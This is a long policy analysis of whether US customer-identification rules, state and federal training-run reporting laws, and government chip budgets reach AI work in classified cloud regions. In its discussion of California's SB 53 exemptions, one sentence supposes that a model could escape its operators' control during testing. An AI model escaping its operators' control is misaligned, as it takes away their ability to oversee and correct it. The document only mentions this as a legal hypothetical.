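If the CIA rented machines in a Top Secret region, the provider would have nothing to verify beyond the fact that the customer was the CIA, which it must establish anyway before letting anyone into the region. If the agency does not count as an entity, it is not a customer under the proposal. If it does, it is also a US person, because Congress created it by statute and its headquarters are in Virginia. No one has a 25 percent ownership stake in it, and the officials who control it are US citizens.

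A US AI company with a clearance is a better test, because companies have founders and investors who may be foreign. If the company signs its own contract with the provider, the customer is a US person, because the company is organized in the United States. A founder who holds a foreign passport but lives in San Francisco is also a US person. The proposal would cover the account only if an individual abroad who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident controlled the company or at least 25 percent of it.

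A foreign investor in a cleared company may keep a large stake while giving up the right to vote it, under a government-approved arrangement. The investor would still be a beneficial owner, because owning 25 percent is enough even without control. In that case the proposal would reach into a classified region, and the provider would have to verify the investor's identity, which the government would already have investigated before granting the clearance.

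A foreign investment fund with the same stake is a harder case because a beneficial owner must be an individual. The provider would have to find a person who controls the fund's holding. The bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean, and many such cases would depend on that definition.

Perhaps more often, the customer would be an agency, not the AI company. The agency could rent the machines and hire the company to develop a model on them. Because the agency would hold the contract with the provider, the provider's identity records would not have to include the company.

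The third customer is a contractor using Amazon's Secret Cloud for Industry. The defense news site Defense One reported the service's launch on June 30, 2026. The service is more like an ordinary commercial cloud than the agency regions are, because the contractor itself is the customer. If customer identification served a purpose inside the air gap, it would probably do so here.

Northrop Grumman, for example, would still pass. It is an American corporation with widely held shares, so no individual owns a quarter of it. A research institution with many foreign scientists on its staff would also pass, because employees are neither customers nor beneficial owners unless they control the institution.

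The proposal treats a US reseller of IaaS as a provider that must check its own customers. A large contractor that rented capacity and charged subcontractors to use some of it might count as a reseller. It would then need a written customer identification program for companies that must already hold clearances to do the work.

### How this compares with a facility clearance

A contractor needs a facility clearance to use Amazon's industry cloud. This clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, the review covers the whole company and its owners, not just a building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles these clearances for the Defense Department and most civilian agencies.

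| | The 2024 proposal | Facility clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | The cloud provider | The government |
| How a company applies | It asks for an account | An agency or a cleared company must sponsor it |
| Where the company may be organized | Anywhere | The United States |
| Foreign ownership that matters | An individual with 25 percent, or with substantial control | Foreign holders with 5 percent must be disclosed, and smaller ones can matter |
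| Other foreign ties | None as such | Foreign debts, income, contracts and directors |
| People examined | Beneficial owners who are not US persons | Senior managers, who must be citizens and hold clearances |
| What follows from a foreign owner | The provider verifies who it is | The government limits the owner's influence or refuses the clearance |

Facility clearance is stricter than the proposed customer-identification rule in almost every respect. For example, BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms manufacturer, does classified work under a special security agreement, which puts cleared US citizens on its board and restricts what the British parent can see and influence. Under the proposal, a cloud provider could treat it as an ordinary American customer. Only individuals count as beneficial owners, so the parent does not qualify, and no individual owns a quarter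 of the parent. The provider would not identify the foreign connection unless it decided that someone in London exercised substantial control.

The clearance process has its own weakness because it relies heavily on companies to disclose their foreign ties and report changes. But the government can check those disclosures against intelligence that Amazon and Oracle don't have. It can also question executives and inspect the site.

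Clearance also gives the government a record of the contractor's computer systems. A contractor needs official approval for each system it will use to process classified information, so some security officer knows that the system exists and roughly what it is for. The proposal's identity records would contain less than this.

### An allied intelligence service

The remaining customers are foreign governments. Britain, Australia and Singapore have all bought air-gapped clouds from American companies, and Japan is considering one. If a foreign government counts as an entity, each is a foreign customer and is not excluded from the proposal the way all the American customers are. Whether the proposal applies then depends on the seller.

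The duties fall on US providers. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that a US provider's foreign subsidiary does not count as a US provider, after several commenters argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond the president's order. A foreign branch does count, because it is legally part of the American company. Amazon could therefore run two identical regions in the same foreign city, one through a subsidiary and one through a branch, and have to check the customer only in the branch's region.

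Australia's region looks like the subsidiary case. In July 2024 the government announced a Top Secret cloud that would cost at least A$2 billion over ten years, with three data centers to be built by an Australian subsidiary of Amazon Web Services. If that subsidiary also holds the contract and runs the service, no US provider is involved, so the proposal would not require an identity check. That would be true even though the Australian and US regions both serve intelligence agencies and probably use much the same hardware and software.

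It is less clear whether the proposal would cover the British regions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had arranged for Amazon to host secret material in Britain for itself and the other intelligence services. Amazon's ordinary British customers usually deal with a Luxembourg company, which would put them outside the proposal, but the intelligence contract is not public and may well be structured differently. Britain's Ministry of Defence also signed a £400 million contract with Google in 2025 for an air-gapped cloud. If the ministry owns or controls the machines, the service might not be IaaS.

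Singapore's defense technology agency chose an isolated region from Oracle in 2025 for the country's defense ministry and armed forces. Japan has not yet chosen a provider. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Oracle is ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though Tokyo could split the work among several companies. Washington has pushed for the project because it wants to share more secrets with Japan without Chinese hackers stealing them. In both countries, whether customer-identification rules applied would depend on whether the American parent, a local company or the government operated the region. Public information doesn't make that clear for either country.

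Using a subsidiary might not fully settle the matter. The proposal defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person that holds an IaaS account to provide the service to somebody else. If the American parent owned the machines and rented them to its subsidiary, which then rented them to the ally, the subsidiary could be a foreign reseller. The parent would then have to ensure that the subsidiary ran its own customer identification program. A subsidiary that owned its machines and took only software from the parent would not have this problem.

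If the proposal did apply, the provider would have to record the ally's name, the locations from which it would use the service, its means of payment, the individuals who control it, and the IP address, date and time of each login. The provider's files would then show where and when a friendly intelligence service works. No ally would willingly accept this, and the US government would have little reason to want it, since it already knows which allies it shares secrets with. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence would presumably support an exemption, but the provider would have to ask for one, and Commerce would have to justify it under a procedure designed to reward companies for fighting hackers.

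### Newer measures aimed at foreign users

Since 2024, most regulatory activity has shifted from identifying customers to licensing what foreign customers may use. On May 13, 2025, the bureau announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports and issued a policy statement on training AI models. Under the statement, companies may need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if they know that the provider will train models for a customer headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who knowingly assist such training may also need a license.

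This guidance gives companies a good reason to find out who their customers are, but it does not create a customer identification program. The reason is that under export-control law, a company that deliberately ignores warning signs can be treated as having known. None of the four customers has its headquarters in an embargoed country, so neither the guidance nor the bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access, which targets companies from the same countries, would affect them.

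Congress has considered giving Commerce a broader power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the department regulate a foreign person's remote use, over a network, of a controlled item such as an advanced chip, if it first determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. When the House voted on the bill in January 2026, the bureau did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

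An air gap would not put a region outside this bill, because "network connection" includes the internet but is not limited to it. Using a foreign subsidiary would not exempt the region either, because the bill covers chips subject to US export law, and advanced American chips generally remain subject to it wherever they go. An Australian analyst in Canberra who used such chips in a data center across town would have remote access as the bill defines it. The bill could therefore reach allied regions that the 2024 proposal leaves out if Commerce decided that an ally's use was a serious risk, which is hard to imagine for Australia or Britain. It would not apply to a US agency's own staff, because the user must be foreign.

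The bill also only gives Commerce the power to regulate. It contains no customer-identification duty, although Commerce might need something similar to enforce a license requirement. Before issuing regulations, Commerce would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed about the risk and the proposed remedy, in a classified setting if necessary. These briefings would cover planned regulations, not particular customers.

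The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill and its Senate companion were still pending on June 25, according to an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its prospects may now depend on the annual defense bill. On December 3 the Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip-export measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Two days later Senator Jim Banks said that measures by several senators were already "baked into" the Senate version, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Neither report names the Remote Access Security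 Act, so it may or may not be among these measures. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A smaller House bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican John Moolenaar introduced it in June. In a classified region, a provider that suspected a foreign adversary of using its machines would be facing a serious espionage case and would go to the agency's security officers long before contacting Commerce.

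### What an identity check would miss

The US government knows the name of each account holder in a classified region, because it either signed the contract itself or cleared the company that did. Allied services are also known to the US officials who share intelligence with them.

A provider's customer records would still omit some of the people who use a classified region. The proposal defines the customer by the contract, and in classified work the contracting party may not be the user. The CIA bought cloud services for the intelligence agencies as a group, so a record could name the CIA when another agency was using the service. An allied officer might log in to an American region under an American account, and an AI company might develop a model there as a contractor without ever dealing with the provider. The agencies concerned would know about each of these people because they approve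 access individually, but they would keep that information in their own clearance and access files, which Commerce could not inspect.

Extending the proposal to users and subcontractors would fill in these names, but it would not show what any of them was running.

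## Whether training-run reporting duties reach classified work

No federal rule now in force requires a developer or cloud company to report a large training run, whether or not it happens in a classified region. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required such reports and made no exception for classified work. California has a narrower law whose text covers some federal contractors, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of these clearly obliges an agency to report a model that its own employees have trained. Whether a reporting duty applies therefore depends largely on whether the agency trains the model itself or hires an AI company to do it.

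### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports from companies that were developing a powerful general-purpose model or showed an intent to develop one. They had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The threshold of 10^26 operations, and the lower one for biological models, applied until Commerce set others.

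The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers.

Section 4.2, which contains all of these duties, does not mention classified work. The drafters knew how to write an exception for national security work, because the preceding section excludes AI used as part of a national security system from the testing guidelines it calls for.

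The cluster report would have affected classified regions most directly. Amazon or Oracle possesses the machines in its regions regardless of who rents them, so the company would have had to disclose the location of a large enough Top Secret data center. A cluster counted only if a single data center could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. The training run in the earlier example would cross the 10^26-operation threshold on 29,000 H100s, less than a third as many. The order's interim definition for foreign training runs required both 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the 10^20 limit, so a provider would not have had to report that run even if a foreign company had paid for it.

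### The September 2024 draft rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed quarterly reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Any US person conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to email the bureau each quarter. The same requirement would have applied to large clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

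The draft also no longer required a cluster's machines to be in one data center, although it raised the minimum speed of the network between them. Several buildings in a classified region might therefore have counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

BIS's draft rule would have covered an AI company that trained a model for the CIA, because the reporting duty depended on who conducted the training run, not who paid for it. But the first notice had to go to an ordinary email address, where the company could not lawfully send classified information. BIS could have arranged a secure channel for later answers, since the draft let it decide their form. The draft's confidentiality protections came from the Defense Production Act, which protects trade secrets by restricting publication of what companies submit but does not authorize anyone to receive classified information.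 If the rule had taken effect unchanged, a contractor on a secret program would have needed either a waiver or a classified channel for filing.

It is less clear whether an agency would have had to report its own run. The draft defined a company broadly enough to include research centers and "any other organized group of persons". However, BIS was relying on its power under the Defense Production Act to demand information from any "person", and the act's definition of that word names state and local governments but not federal agencies. That definition and the usual presumption that "person" excludes the federal government suggest that agencies would not have had to report. BIS also wanted the reports to learn what American industry could supply for defense, and that purpose would not require surveying the Defense Department.

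### What the revocation removed

President Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The September draft never became a final rule.

The revocation removed the legal basis for the training-run reports in the January 2024 cloud proposal, but not for most of its customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it published the proposal that the reports came from the 2023 order alone. In a message to Congress, printed as U.S. *House Document 118-75*, Biden had tied them to the national emergency over malicious hacking. That emergency continues, so a president could revive the reports with a new order. Without one, Commerce has no presidential instruction to require them and probably cannot finish that half of the proposal.

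The government may still have the power to survey AI developers despite the revocation. In its September draft, BIS traced its survey authority to a 2012 executive order that delegates powers under the Defense Production Act. Commerce could use that authority again as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the act in force.

Even if it had taken full effect, the January 2024 proposal would have produced few reports from classified regions. A provider would have had to report when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking, which again excludes American agencies and contractors. The rule might have covered an allied intelligence service that rented directly from a US provider, because the duty depended on what the model could do, regardless of what the service intended.

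### California's law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does not require anyone to report a training run as such. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties depend on its revenue and what it does with the model, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

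- Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a report covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions.
- Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
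- A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send the emergency office regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. An AI company that trains a model in a Top Secret region and hands it to an agency for operational use has therefore probably deployed it, even though the public will never see it. If the law had no exceptions, the company would have to describe the model on its website.

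But SB 53 has several exceptions, which together leave little that a developer would have to disclose about a secret program. A developer may redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. It must describe and justify each redaction only as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full version for five years. The redaction clause does not cover the summaries and incident reports sent privately to the emergency office. To withhold information from those, a contractor would rely on another clause, which says the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. Contracts for classified work forbid unauthorized disclosure, so a contractor could easily show a conflict for classified details, but less easily for anything the agency had already made public.

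The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. The California State Assembly lists this among the exemptions that legislators added while narrowing the bill. If an agency used a model for a lawful cyberattack, the contractor would not have to assess the resulting danger for California. The exemption might not apply if a model escaped its operators' control during testing, because the risk might come from the model's own behavior rather than from lawful government activity.

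Fine-tuning is probably the more common case in a classified region. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training and for any later modification by the same developer toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. If Google adapts a Gemini model for an intelligence agency, the adapted version may be a substantial modification that needs its own redacted report. If a smaller contractor adapts a model that Google trained, the contractor probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because it hasn't used 10^26 operations. The agency's version could then exist without anyone having a duty to report it.

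SB 53 does not define "person", so its text leaves open whether an agency could be a frontier developer. The US Constitution settles that question, as explained below.

### New York's law

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person as an individual, a business or "any other nongovernmental organization", so the law does not cover an agency that trains its own model. It does cover a private contractor if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

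Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Most of the wording matches California's, including the 10^26 threshold, the national security redactions and the exclusion of lawful federal activity. New York requires incident reports to be sent within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

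New York's law has no exception for conflicts with federal contracts. This probably makes no difference for classified facts, because federal secrecy law overrides a state reporting duty anyway. It could matter for unclassified facts that a contract keeps confidential. To withhold those, a developer could cite the contract itself under California's law, but would need a federal law or a constitutional argument under New York's.

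The act also requires large developers to file a statement every two years that names the company and, if it is private, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. A developer may not build or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The statement identifies developers but does not list their models or training runs. A company that had already filed because of its commercial products would have nothing to add when it started a secret project.

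The federal government may challenge the law for other reasons. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, warned that the Justice Department might sue, because the White House had just issued an order aimed at curbing state AI laws.

### How far a state can reach

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a state cannot directly regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal facilities in Kentucky did not need state air-pollution permits because Congress had not clearly agreed to them. California therefore could not make the National Security Agency (NSA) file reports on its models, even if "person" in SB 53 includes federal agencies.

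Contractors have less protection, because a state may generally apply its ordinary laws to them if it does not discriminate against the federal government or interfere too much with federal work. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a state rule that made out-of-state suppliers report the liquor they shipped to military bases. That is a close precedent for a state that wants reports from companies supplying AI to the military, but states have special powers over alcohol, and the case did not involve classified information.

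*Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956) favors the contractor. The court held that Arkansas could not require a state license from a company building facilities at an Air Force base, because the federal government had already judged the company fit for the job. New York's filing requirement is similar in that a developer may not work in the state without filing, but it is milder because the state does not judge the developer's competence. A court might well uphold the requirement for a contractor's commercial models but bar New York from using it to stop a classified project.

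### The customer check that California vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have gone further than any of the federal proposals on customer checks. It applied to companies operating clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model (one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million), the company would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computers for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model.

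These duties covered domestic customers as well as foreign ones. They also required the provider to ask what the customer was running, which Commerce's customer-identification rules did not. The provider would have kept records for seven years, including the network addresses the customer logged in from, and given them to California's attorney general on request. It would also have needed a way to shut down the customer's models quickly.

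If a federal agency counted as a customer, a provider with a large enough classified region would have had to keep a file on the agency for a state official, but federal secrecy law would have blocked the official from seeing most of it. An intelligence agency would have found an outside shutdown system even less acceptable, although the bill gave the controls to the provider, not the state.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The veto led to an expert working group, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. The group's recommendations informed SB 53, which became law in 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold but does not require customer checks.

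### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a true training-run report. A company that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, a tenth of the American threshold, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends. The duty applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it would not cover a model built in an American classified region solely for American agencies.

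Article 2(3) of the act excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. It also leaves national security to the member states. The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, but the notification duty applies to the underlying *models*, so the exclusion does not clearly cover that duty. Still, a French company that trained a model only for France's intelligence services would very likely not have to give notice, because it would never place the model on the market.

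Suppose the same company sells its model to banks and also to the defense ministry. The model is no longer exclusively military, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the act's other requirements. The ministry's use remains excluded. A special version made for military targeting can also be excluded, but not the commercial model it came from. If the ministry later gives a military system to hospitals or ordinary police, the act applies to the new use.

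This arrangement covers most of the models that now reach classified networks, because companies usually train them for commercial customers first. Google must still notify the Commission about a large Gemini model even if a US agency receives a copy. But the notification would cover only the commercial model, so the Commission might not learn about the copy.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

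President Trump's June 2, 2026, order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days.

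The threshold depends on a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, not on how much computing power it took to train. The NSA director sets the threshold through a classified testing process, so developers may not know whether their models qualify until they ask. Under the order, this part cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a framework could leave gaps if major developers stay out or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

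The order doesn't exclude models built for agencies, but the framework is of little use for them. It is meant to let the government examine a model before others get it. If a contractor builds a model only for an intelligence agency, part of the government already has it, and the contractor may never release it to other partners. The framework also has no procedure for one agency to inform another, and an agency that trains its own model doesn't fit the framework's description of an AI developer.

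The administration has since asked for more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a news briefing of December 4, reports that the SI Force, the White House's task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor of a company's commercial models would still need clearance and an agency's permission to examine its classified ones.

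### Models that nobody releases

A duty that begins at public release does not apply to a model that stays secret. The two state laws cover somewhat more, because "deploy" includes giving a model to a single customer. They also require large developers to summarize the risks of models they use only internally. An AI company could therefore have to give California a risk summary for a model it never sold, if it used the model to write its own software and had assessed the risk.

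A reporting rule triggered by a model's release works poorly when the same agency develops and uses the model, because the agency never hands it to a third party. Moving the trigger to internal use would not help a state, since state law cannot compel the agency to report that use. A federal law would have to name agencies as developers or put the reporting duty on the cloud company that supplies the machines.

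Reports triggered by training are better suited to secret projects because they can be required before anyone has decided whether to release the model. Biden's order, for example, required information about planned runs. Many large runs may produce models that are not dangerous, but reporting them all is tolerable for classified work, since there may be very few large classified runs and each report could be short.

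### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The main candidates are now three newer or revised proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation program for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

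The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to covering secret work. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models improve or what resources go into developing them. Such limits would be hard to enforce unless CAISI knew about training runs. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but Commerce would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

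Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. If the bill defines release as making a model public, a contractor could deliver one to an agency without approval. Like MONITOR, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check developers. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill's July version, which Trahan cosponsored, included duties such as audits and incident reports that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

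Hashim and colleagues describe all three proposals as regulating AI companies, so they would cover a contractor unless the final text exempted classified work. An agency's own project would be covered only if Congress defined developers to include agencies. Even then, Commerce would be in a weak position to block a model that the defense secretary wanted. SAFE's evaluators could be useful inside a contractor, but they would need the right clearances, and an agency could keep them out of a special access program.

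Other bills focus on emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, which helps only if officials already know the model exists.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If that approach prevailed, contractors could be freed from state duties to report incidents and internal-use risks without taking on a federal duty to report training. The three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Any of these bills, like the Remote Access Security Act, will have to be reintroduced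 if it has not passed by January.

### The duties compared

The table covers cases where the model stays classified and no special waiver applies. "Contractor" means a US AI company that trains the model for a US agency.

| Duty and status | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | A contractor's model | An agency's own model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order, developer reports (revoked) | Developer to Commerce | More than 10^26 operations, including planned runs | Covered, but with no classified way to file | Probably not covered |
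| 2023 order, cluster reports (revoked) | Whoever possesses the cluster, to Commerce | Peak of 10^20 operations per second | Depends on the cluster | A cloud company's cluster covered; an agency's probably not |
| January 2024 proposal (unfinished; basis for reports revoked) | Cloud provider to Commerce | Foreign person able to train a large model | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer to the public and the state emergency office | Deployment, incidents and internal use of models above 10^26 | Covered, with broad exceptions | Not covered |
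| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developer to the public and a state financial office | Much the same, with a link to New York | Covered, with redactions and federal secrecy law | Not covered |
| California SB 1047, customer checks (vetoed) | Provider keeps records for the attorney general | Customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model | Covered on paper | Unclear |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer to the European Commission | More than 10^25 operations, for the European market | Not covered unless also sold in Europe | Not covered |
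| June 2026 order (voluntary) | Developer to federal agencies | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Voluntary, with little purpose | No procedure |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developer to evaluators from Commerce | Internal or external deployment | Probably covered | Only if Congress includes agencies |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Developer to a regulator in Commerce | Release | Depends on the meaning of "release" | Probably not covered |
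| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developer to independent checkers and a regulator in Commerce | Varies with the developer's size in the July version | Probably covered if the developer is large enough | Only if Congress includes agencies |

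## Whether classified regions have enough computing power for a very large training run

Classified regions probably could not have hosted a training run of 10^26 operations in the spring of 2026. Intelligence agencies then lacked the chips to run some of the newest commercial models, and training a model takes far more chips than running one. That would change if Amazon installs the 100,000 chips it has announced for classified work, since fewer than an eighth of them could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. No company or agency has published a count of the AI chips now running in a classified region, so estimates of present capacity rely on indirect evidence.

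### The 2026 shortage

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Part of the money was for infrastructure that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which joins a general-purpose processor to two graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A shortage of advanced chips had hampered efforts by the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, because those versions needed Grace Blackwell. Anthropic's Mythos model could run on older chips, though less efficiently. The White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using Mythos even though the Defense Department had designated Anthropic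 a supply chain threat.

The agencies faced a long wait even if Congress approved the money at once. Grace Blackwell systems need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity, and the agencies had not budgeted in earlier years for buildings that could supply both. They run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud, but Amazon can't quickly convert a commercial data center for them because classified facilities are physically separate and follow stricter security rules.

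This account comes from unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman complained about leaks and "unverified claims" but did not specifically deny the shortage.

Agencies that could not find enough Grace Blackwell systems to test ChatGPT almost certainly did not have 10,000 of them free for a training run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school*, reports that Nvidia gave the Naval Postgraduate School the US military's first system of this kind in July. A DGX GB300 is one rack of 72 GPUs and would need about 44 years to perform 10^26 operations. Classified regions may hold many older chips, but the earlier example required 29,000 H100s, and nobody outside the government and its providers knows whether any region has that many.

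The government owns at least one classified machine that is large enough, although it is not in a cloud region. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulates nuclear weapons on about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. If the laboratory used the whole machine for training instead, it could perform 10^26 operations in two to three months.

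### What Congress has done since

Congress has not publicly approved the $9 billion, and any future approval may be secret. The House Intelligence Committee approved its annual authorization bill in July, with AI among its priorities (Vance, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, 2026). The Senate's version has eleven sections on AI, on subjects such as targeting, autonomous software agents and chip exports, but none is about buying computing power (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

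That absence proves little, because the committee put the spending amounts in a classified annex. The main public figure is the administration's $81.9 billion request for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most national intelligence spending. The $9 billion chip request would equal about 11 percent of that total. The director of national intelligence disclosed the total in April, before the chip request became public, so it is unclear whether the total includes the chip money.

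An authorization bill sets policy and spending limits, but an appropriations bill provides the money. The Senate's defense appropriations bill would give the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies nearly $1.1 trillion. *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, begins with main priorities that include munitions, drones and shipbuilding but not AI computing. The bill could still fund chips under a broader heading or in secret.

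Administration officials were also moving $800 million from other purposes to acquire computing capacity sooner. The agencies were likely to receive that money first, since it did not depend on the larger request.

The Defense Department has asked for far more money for its own machines. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department's AI Arsenal initiative would spend $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 on secure data centers, supercomputers and GPUs. An official told DefenseScoop that the initiative was an investment in "government-owned AI infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion request for data centers that could run classified systems without relying on commercial clouds. It is unclear whether the $4.2 billion is part of the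 $29.5 billion.

The department may not get all of this. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that it built parts of its 2027 plans around roughly $350 billion from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators thought such a bill was unlikely. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to funding core programs with one-time money. It moved nearly $69 billion of such requests into the annual budget, but it is unclear how much of that, if any, was for AI Arsenal.

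New sites could also take longer to approve. The House's defense spending bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

### What is planned and what is running

Amazon has announced the largest expansion. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity to its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction due to begin in 2026. Customers would get software for training and customizing models as well as running them. Amazon did not say how much capacity each kind of region would get, and GovCloud holds no classified information, so the classified share could be anything from a small part to nearly all of it.

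A Blackwell GPU uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. If Amazon used all 1.3 gigawatts for such chips, it could run about 650,000 of them. The real number will be lower because some of the power will go to conventional supercomputing.

Amazon's figures work out to about $38 million per megawatt. At that price, the government's $9 billion request would pay for around 230 megawatts, or somewhat more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and the buildings to house them, and its $800 million request would pay for about 10,000. Agencies usually rent this capacity, so the cost would depend on the contract and how long they kept the machines.

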